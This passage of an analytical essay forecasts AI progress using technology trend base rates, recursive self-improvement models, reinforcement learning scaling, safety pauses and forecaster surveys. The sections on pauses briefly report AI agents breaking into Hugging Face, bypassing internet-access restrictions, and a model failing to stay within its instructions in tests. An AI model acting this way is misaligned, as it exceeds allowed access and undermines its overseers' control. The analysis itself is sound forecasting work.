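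The two changes in density multiply to about 0.6, so Intel ended up improving more slowly than the industry had before the speed-up. Other manufacturers may have slowed less. The slowdown looked mild at first. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) report in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that Intel's chief executive had described a cycle of about two and a half years. The wait turned out to be twice as long.

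Prices are a less reliable guide. The official American index showed microprocessor prices falling only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, but Byrne and colleagues estimate that they fell 42% a year after adjusting for performance. The index tracked the price of each chip model over time, so it missed most of the improvement once Intel had largely stopped cutting the listed prices of older models when it released better ones. Flamm argues that the estimates showing faster declines probably leave out chip features that affect price. In a simulation where true quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, controlling for speed alone gave an estimated fall of $75.

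This dispute is more about how large the slowdown was than whether it happened. Byrne and colleagues also found that performance growth fell, from 60% a year in the 1990s to 29% after 2004, on a measure that gives more credit for multiple cores. That is a slope ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.34 on Flamm's integer tests. On both measures, processors kept improving exponentially at a lower rate and did not level off toward a fixed ceiling, as an S-curve would predict.

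### A base rate from 53 technologies

A forecaster also needs to know how far ordinary trends stray from their past when nobody has selected them for jumps. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies, most of them chemicals, along with computer hardware, energy, consumer goods and DNA sequencing. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

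y next year = y this year + μ + random shock

The drift μ is the technology's usual annual change, which is negative when costs fall, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Every shock permanently changes the level from which later progress starts, so the model produces a small level shift every year, but the underlying slope never changes.

To forecast τ years ahead, an analyst estimates μ as the average of the last m annual changes and extends it. The variance of the forecast error is then:

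K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast looks. With five years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and at ten years the second is twice the first. Long forecasts from short series therefore fail mainly because of error in the estimated growth rate, even if the true rate stays constant.

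The model's shocks are normally distributed around zero on a logarithmic scale, so a technology's cost is as likely to be half the forecast as twice the forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested this assumption of symmetry by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. Up to 11 years ahead, the errors were not significantly biased in either direction. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

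The squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that 63% of each year's shock repeats in the following year. Under this assumption, a run of good years can look like a new growth rate even if the underlying rate has not changed. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year. With the correction, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price after ten years would be 37% of its starting level, with a standard deviation of about a factor of two either way.

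Real changes of slope occur in the data, and their effects are part of the measured errors. They were apparently not common enough to make old data useless, because Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to the 16 years they could test properly. But they cite studies of computers that found superexponential improvement over longer periods, so a constant rate may hold for only about 50 years or less.

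Their sample probably understates slowdowns. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. That is sensible for a study of improving technologies, but someone forecasting early in a technology's history cannot know whether it will stop improving. Including the 13 would probably shift the forecast errors toward progress being slower than predicted.

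Changes in production do not seem to explain most of the forecast errors. Wright's law predicts that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If faster production causes faster progress, the law should forecast better than a method based on time alone. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. This is weak evidence, because the two methods give nearly the same forecast whenever production grows steadily.

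### What S-curves can and cannot predict

Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that exponential growth must end, but that we can't infer from this when it will. He is responding to a common argument against continued AI progress, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that a trend was about to level off, only for it to continue. Alexander's examples include United Nations projections of falling birth rates, official forecasts of solar power, and the S-curve fitted to METR's time horizons, which the next model exceeded.

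One technology can also replace another before the overall trend levels off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its limits. According to Alexander, the record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because no one had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft alone would have put the limit far too low.

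For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the assumption that a process is typically about halfway through its life. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is:

a / (a + x)

The AI trend has lasted about seven years, counting from 2019, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of changing within two. The rule does not predict the direction of the change, which could be a speed-up. These odds depend on when the trend began. If the growth rate last changed in spring 2024, as the capabilities index suggests, the trend is only about two and a half years old and has a 44% chance of changing within two years.

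Alexander's list of failed forecasts has the same selection problem as AI Impacts' list of jumps, because it includes only premature predictions of a slowdown. Simple extrapolation can fail just as badly. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. In an optimistic official scenario, it would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 it supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity.

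The best way to argue that a technology will saturate is to identify a particular limit and explain why no replacement will be ready in time. People could make this argument about chips without fitting a curve to past performance. Engineers could measure the heat that stopped clock speeds from rising. Each generation also cost more to design, from under $30 million for an advanced chip in 2004 to $270 million ten years later. Intel had possible successors to the conventional transistor in mind but did not know which would work. Alexander accepts arguments of this kind and asks sceptics of AI progress to supply one. The limits on spending, chip supply and training time are a reasonable start to an argument that compute growth will slow. They are a weaker start to one about capability, because new training methods can also raise it.

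### How well AI fits the comparison

Chips are probably the closest precedent for AI. Progress in both fields depends on many separate improvements and on heavy investment, and Flamm describes chip progress as self-reinforcing, because cheaper computers made it cheaper to design the next chips. This feedback continued for decades but did not prevent a slowdown. That is a reason not to assume that feedback always produces acceleration, though computers did only part of the design work and people did the rest.

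*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives two reasons why AI might differ from earlier technologies and have a sharp break in its progress. AI might take over nearly all the research that improves it, and general intelligence might become far more powerful beyond some threshold. The evidence for a threshold is the large gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees despite their similar DNA. This is a single case, produced by evolution rather than by engineers, and it is offered only as light support.

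Grace also found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in product features, such as ship size, but 0.7 in other measures. The three trends that tracked something close to net value had no jumps, although they were also the hardest to measure. If AI follows this pattern, single benchmarks will break more often than broad indices or economic output, and a jump on one test will be weak evidence about progress on other measures.

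AI is also improving faster than almost any technology in these datasets. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year. The fastest technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample, DNA sequencing, had a rate of 0.84, and most were below 0.1. Faster technologies were more erratic, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. Extending that relationship to AI gives a K of about 0.9. With five years of data behind the forecast, two years of growth at a four-month doubling time would then be about one standard deviation above the old trend, and an equally large shortfall would be just as likely. This calculation is rough because it applies a rule for costs to a measure of ability and goes beyond the range of the data, but it suggests that a speed-up like the recent one is within the normal variation of a technology improving this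 fast.

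## What could speed progress up and what could slow it down

Older technologies provide a base rate for trend breaks, but few of them contributed much to the research that improved them. AI increasingly does, which could keep shortening the doubling time of its capabilities. Scarce data and compute, methods that reach their limits, and deliberate pauses could lengthen it.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

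AI has contributed to AI research for years. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a better way to train neural networks, found in 2016, and a faster way to multiply matrices, found in 2022. Such contributions create a feedback loop, because better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. But each gain is harder to find than the last, so the loop can speed up or die out.

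*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares these two forces in an extreme case, where AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

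The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. One doubling of software then requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce is also twice as large by then, which halves the time:

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

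This is below 1 whenever r is above 1, which is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Starting from a first doubling that takes two months:

| r | Work compared with last doubling | Time compared with last doubling | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 3 times | 1.5 times | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.71 | 1.5 times | 0.75 times | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 |

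The times in the last row never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good by then. In reality, r would have to fall as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Eth and Davidson estimate r from periods when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast total research effort grew. Their central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures cover only efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training.

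Eth and Davidson then cut their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more compute for experiments and the AIs in this scenario would not. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 0.7 times as long. They put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration at 30% to 60%, assuming nobody intervenes to prevent it. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the conclusion largely depends on it. Fixed hardware may matter less because more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But if the important ideas show their value only at full scale, r could be well below 1.

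Even with r below 1, full automation would at first cause a large break upward, though the speed-up would not last. Eth and Davidson guess that the extra workforce could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Training time could slow progress. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. If runs cannot get shorter, they limit how often a better model becomes available for AI research. Developers could shorten them by using part of each efficiency gain for speed, but that leaves less of the gain for making the next model more capable.

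### How strong the loop is now

AI does not yet do all of the research, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated AI researcher as the company's goal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also applies while people and AI work together. Progress accelerates by itself, without growth in staff or compute, if:

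return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the ratio to 1. For the third term, they estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one ECI point higher must make research about 15% more productive, because gaining the next point takes about 15% more research effort.

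The best available estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, and a 9% gain per point compounds to fourfold over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the gain per point would be only about 4%.

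The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold, when every stage of development is included. With the other values unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the reported gain would exceed it. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

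Newer survey answers are also inconclusive. The gain that Anthropic's staff reported rose from fourfold to twelvefold between April and October 2026. If capability grew at 15 points a year over those six months, the reported gain rose by about 16% per point, close to the original threshold. If capability grew twice as fast, the reported gain rose by about 8% per point. Both figures rest on the same informal polls and are probably too high.

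The effect of each point may also be rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from the same work in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate how strong the loop is now.

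In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall that large would mean that 16 ECI points had multiplied research productivity by only 1.3 to 1.6. That is much less than Anthropic's staff reported, but close to the low end of a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust researchers' reports of their own productivity. Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's later assessment of Anthropic weakens that argument, at least for well-specified tasks at one company.

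A doubling of the pace at Anthropic would not show that the loop had passed the threshold, however. Suppose each gain in capability leads, through better research, to a further gain half as large. That gain produces another of a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and the total approaches twice the original gain. If staff and compute keep growing as before, a loop at strength f eventually multiplies the growth rate by:

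1 / (1 − f)

If the feedback strength f is half its critical value of 1, the growth rate doubles and then stays at that level, which would be a single slope change. Growth would keep accelerating only if f kept rising or reached 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction using a "reproduction number" for improvements in AI. In that model, a loop can pass its threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast even if the loop hasn't passed it.

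### How an acceleration could run out

The loop can also weaken. AI is likely to help more with some parts of model development than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose two steps in training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient lets the same compute do 1.8 times as much, and making it a hundred times as efficient raises this only to 1.98. Progress would look fast at first, then almost stop until AI could improve the other step too. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed.

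A second limit is the compute available to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can grow that much only if it starts at 1% or less. If it had started at 0.1%, it would now be 10% and could grow at most tenfold more. Part of AI's recent contribution to research may therefore come from rapid growth in this share, which cannot last even if the models keep getting better.

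It is unclear whether better algorithms would help much if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which algorithmic improvements raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Many past improvements have helped large models much more than small ones, which gives the model some support. But developers may have found those improvements because they expected to keep building larger models. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found different ones.

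A shortage of data could also slow progress. AI can write mathematics problems, discard those whose answers fail a check, and train on the rest. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works well for mathematics and code, but AI may need new methods to learn other skills from fewer examples. Getting data can also involve non-technical work. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. If AI speeds up only work that a computer can check, benchmarks in mathematics and programming could break upward while progress elsewhere stays on trend.

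The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes that AI research is a poor fit for this kind of progress. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he compares the field to mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly by working with great persistence on problems that were easier than they looked. Many AI experiments do produce a score that a program can check. But a promising result in a small model may not hold in a large one, so it needs further testing, unlike a proof that a computer has verified.

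Revenue creates a slower loop, because more capable models earn more money, which companies can spend on compute. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. The company's compute cannot grow nearly that fast for long, because the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Local opposition to data centres can slow the growth of compute further. It led developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the United States in the same three months, according to another count in the Cunningham paper.

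### Why time horizons might speed up without the loop

Time horizons could grow faster and faster even if AI contributed nothing to research. A person who can complete a week-long software project already knows how to plan, test and correct mistakes. A month-long project may need more of the same skills but few new ones. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks, by contrast, requires many new skills. If each doubling of the horizon takes less additional ability than the last, steady progress in ability produces superexponential growth in the horizon.

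Steady improvement in error correction could make the length of tasks that AI can complete grow faster and faster. Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake on 1% of the steps in a task and later fixes 90% of those mistakes. An unfixed mistake then ruins the task at an average of one step in a thousand, so the AI has an even chance of completing a task of about 690 steps, which is its horizon. Fixing 95% of mistakes would double the horizon to about 1,390 steps, and fixing 99% would multiply it by five again, to about 6,900. If the share of mistakes fixed rose by the same number of percentage points each year, the horizon would grow superexponentially and become infinite once the AI fixed every mistake.

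The weak point is the assumption of steady gains. The last few mistakes may be much harder to fix than the first ones, and raising the share of mistakes corrected from 98% to 99% may take as much progress as raising it from 90% to 95%. Horizons would then grow exponentially again, since each of these steps halves the number of uncorrected mistakes.

The main objection is that long projects require different skills. A researcher may learn only after three weeks that the original question was a poor one, and must then use what they learned to choose a better one. Short tasks rarely test this skill. They are also easier to train on, because a developer can run thousands of one-hour tasks for the cost of a few month-long ones and find out sooner whether each attempt succeeded. METR's tasks are mostly well specified and easy to score, so they may hide the difficulty of long projects.

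Public data since 2024 have fitted a constant doubling time better than a shrinking one, but the argument for a shrinking one applies mainly to tasks of a week or more, which METR's set barely covers. Comparing time horizons with the ECI would help explain a future speed-up. If horizons accelerated while the ECI kept rising at the same rate, longer tasks would probably be getting relatively easier. Acceleration in both would mean that ability was improving faster. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending either the seven-month or the four-month doubling trend much past one month of work, partly because automated research could speed up growth and limits on compute could slow it.

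### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The faster growth since 2024 began too early for the research feedback loop to explain it. On the capabilities index, it started about ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Reinforcement learning is a more likely cause, because developers began to use it much more heavily around the time growth sped up, and it could be scaled up unusually far.

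Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 unit on reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute 100-fold would bring it to 100 units and only double the total. Another 100-fold increase would bring it to 10,000 units and multiply the total by about 50. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A further million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

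Growth could slow sharply. Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for the later stages of training grew tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. Once this compute takes up most of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget, about fivefold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of this compute, reinforcement learning would add about a quarter as much ability each year as before.

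On this basis, the commentary that described growth as accelerating from threefold to tenfold a year also predicted that it would slow in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. Horizons would still remain about ten times as long as on the old trend, or about two years ahead of it, because two years at a doubling time of three and a half months produce about seven doublings, compared with between three and four at seven months. Once it is over, a temporary slope change like this looks like a level shift.

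In reply to a similar argument, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate its own development, said their model already allows for a temporary boost. Their median estimate of the current doubling time was 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. They also doubted that much of the progress came from models using more compute on each answer. In METR's tests of GPT-5, the older GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of roughly ten minutes, however much compute it used, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours. Extra compute per answer therefore cannot explain the whole difference, though better reinforcement learning still might.

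By autumn 2026, public data showed no clear return to the old rate, and the capabilities index was still rising at 14 points a year. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, it would have reached about 7.7 hours by April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's estimated horizon was 17.4 hours, with a lower bound of 8.5. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but it comes from one model, whose size may have given it a one-off advantage. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still prove right.

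The overall trend could also have stayed straight because AI's growing help with research offset a fading boost from reinforcement learning. This fits METR's view that AI became the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration only after late 2025. But companies do not publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell whether its rapid expansion has ended.

### Pauses, delayed releases and agreements

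In 2026, AI companies also slowed some of their own work for safety reasons. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

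Even a complete halt of two weeks would be too short to see in the trend. At a doubling time of four months, it costs about 0.12 of a doubling, which leaves the time horizon 8% below where it would have been. Longer halts cost more:

| Length of complete halt | Doublings lost | Level compared with no halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.12 | 8% lower |
| 6 weeks | 0.35 | 21% lower |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 41% lower |
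| 4 months | 1 | 50% lower |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 65% lower |

METR's error on a single model is about one doubling, so a halt would have to last about four months to set progress back by as much as that error. On the capabilities index, two weeks of progress is about half a point. The August pauses also probably slowed progress less than a complete halt of the same length would have, because researchers could still design experiments and prepare data. Anthropic still finished training two new models between August and October.

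OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered other training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, as well as running them with access to tools. The limit on tool access matters for the research feedback loop because if staff cannot use their best agents, research loses AI's help as well as training time. OpenAI made the restart depend on better safeguards and did not set a date, so how much the pause slowed progress depends on how long it lasted and how many models it covered.

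A delayed release can distort the public record of AI progress. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model already existed, so cancelling its release did not undo the progress behind it, but outsiders could not test it. If a release that would have kept the capabilities index on trend comes three months late, the public frontier can fall up to 3.5 points behind the trend and then catch up at once. An analyst could mistake this for a slowdown followed by a speed-up.

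A lasting agreement to go slower would have a much larger effect than a short pause, because it would change the slope of the trend and the delay would keep growing. A pause causes only a small level shift if growth then returns to its old rate. If companies agreed to progress 10% more slowly, they would be two weeks behind the old trend after 20 weeks, the same delay as from a complete two-week halt, and about ten weeks behind after two years. If they agreed to lengthen the doubling time from four months to eight, time horizons would be one doubling below the old trend after eight months and three doublings below it after two years.

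Several people who could negotiate an agreement have called for something similar. In June, Anthropic asked for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, Hindustan Times reports. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the full text of a joint statement warning that society may need "the option to buy time". Its signatories, who include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, another AI developer, also describe intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

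That pressure makes short pauses easier to adopt than a lasting slowdown. A company can stop for two weeks without falling far behind, but if it halves its growth rate, it falls further behind every month unless its competitors do the same. By November, people were still debating whether to slow down at all. *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, supports rules that keep people in control of AI development but warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous.

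Governments and companies might react to the pace of progress as it changes. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when many countries tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell. Similar reactions to AI could keep growth roughly constant even if the research feedback loop would otherwise accelerate or die out. But they would have to be quick. If the doubling time of AI time horizons fell from four months to two, horizons would quadruple in about four months, which would put them one doubling above the old trend.

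## What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about whether the next break will speed progress up or slow it down. Most predict a single path or the date of a milestone, and few give probabilities for both a speed-up and a slowdown.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

In the pilot survey of August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about a break, but only an upward one. According to METR, the eight experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow at three times its 2018–2024 rate over some two-year period before 2029. The ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. Both groups doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much, and they saw better post-training as the most likely source of faster growth in effective compute.

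The participants then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had reached certain levels of research skill. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. One participant pointed out that the tasks are few and fixed, so developers may end up training AI specifically for them. Another thought the tasks hardly measure novelty or open-ended planning. The groups disagreed again under a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agrees AI can replace human researchers. The AI experts then considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

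METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The medians move closer, but the experts' median rises by only half a point, which suggests that the superforecasters would be the ones to change their minds. The experts' median may have changed so little because they already thought AI would probably pass the test. The small sample could also explain it, since the median of eight answers can stay the same while individual answers change a lot, and on several questions the participants differed by orders of magnitude. Five of the eight experts had a relevant degree or research experience, and METR does not regard them as representative of the field.

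To meet the deadline, growth would have to average three times the old rate over two years, starting no later than the beginning of 2027, because the period must end before 2029. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times an earlier rate, is well short of that and covers only one company. It still slightly favours the higher of the two forecasts, because a tripling is more likely to follow a near-doubling than no change in the rate.

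### A panel that expected the old doubling time

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median answers, along with the year in which each group expected the horizon to reach eight hours. The growth rates follow from those answers:

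| Group | Horizon at end of 2026 | Implied doubling time to end of 2026 | Eight hours reached | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29–39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10–20 months |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 85–93 months |

For the rest of 2026, the experts and superforecasters expected almost exactly the seven-month doubling time that METR had published a year earlier. At the recent pace of one doubling every 129 days, the horizon would have reached about six hours by the end of December.

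METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's end-of-year forecast and was less than 10% below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened, so the panelists could have known that a strong model was coming, but not how METR would score it.

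The last column of the table is more surprising. A record can only rise, so a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030 is equivalent to a median forecast of eight hours for 2030. The two answers can therefore be read as points on one path, and for the experts that path slows to a doubling every two and a half to three years. METR's data show no period of growth that slow. From Mythos Preview's horizon, even the old trend of doubling every seven months would reach eight hours in early 2027. Few panelists probably expected so large a slowdown consciously. More likely, they answered the two questions separately and chose a round year some way off for the second because it felt prudent.

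### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has shortened its estimates of the current doubling time. Its forecasters put it at 5.5 months when they published their model at the turn of the year. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had since lowered his estimate to 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland had lowered his to 4.5. They did so because they had switched to METR's new task set, on which the trend is steeper, because three newly measured models had kept to the fast trend of 2024 onward, and because they had reconsidered what the older data implied.

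Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.4. This change was a correction to their estimate of current growth, due partly to a change in the measure used, rather than a forecast that growth would speed up by that much.

The milestone they forecast is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The trend explains only part of these shifts. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at his new rate, even if AI improves no faster.

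His central forecast also implies acceleration. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, 10.4 doublings above the 1.5-hour record of February 2026. To reach that length by mid-2028, the horizon would have to double every 2.7 months on average, compared with the 4 months he estimated for the present.

By August the group had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons at all, partly because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

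months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Reaching the milestone would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts it around May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's trend, and this would move the date to November 2027. Kokotajlo also treats 1.04, from a METR study that may have been biased downward, as something like a lower bound on current uplift. Starting from that value, the same formula gives spring 2030. The uncertainty about current uplift therefore affects the date more than the uncertainty about its growth rate.

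All this left the group's forecasts slightly earlier than in April. However, the forecasters expect one trend, Anthropic's revenue growth, to slow. Revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, and they assume it will grow five- to sevenfold a year from here, a slope ratio of 0.7 to 0.85.

The forecasters also state that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They deliberately leave out pauses, regulation and agreements because they think a forecast without them is more informative. That choice is defensible, but it excludes a class of downward breaks, so anyone who wants to know what will actually happen has to account for those breaks separately.

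### Ryan Greenblatt and the pace of 2026

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, expected METR's horizon to double about every 170 days over the following two years. He thought progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but that a one-time jump at OpenAI's o3 might explain the difference.

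GPT-5's time horizon is about three and a half hours on METR's new tasks. Starting from there, a forecast with a 170-day doubling time would have put the horizon at between nine and ten hours by April 2026. Mythos Preview's estimated horizon was 17.4 hours, with an uncertainty interval that starts at 8.5 hours. The forecast was probably too low, but it still falls within the interval for this one model.

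Greenblatt then expected 2026 to be a bit slower than 2025, because he thought reinforcement learning had used up some easy gains and companies had been letting AI spend more on each task. By the spring, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he instead expected 2026 to be a decent amount faster. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute during the year. He had also seen AIs complete software projects that would take a person months.

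His largest error concerned tasks where an AI can easily check its own work. He had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was around twenty times as long. An AI that can write its own tests can keep correcting its mistakes. He saw less change on skills that are harder to check, a difference that a single answer to whether AI would speed up in 2026 would have hidden. AIs still showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, and he thought this was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act over many steps.

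He was more cautious about how much AI was speeding up AI research. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that AI sped up engineers 1.6-fold but overall progress only 1.15- to 1.2-fold. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Using that same range for algorithms, Cotra's square-root rule for labour gives nearly the same result, 1.16 to 1.21.

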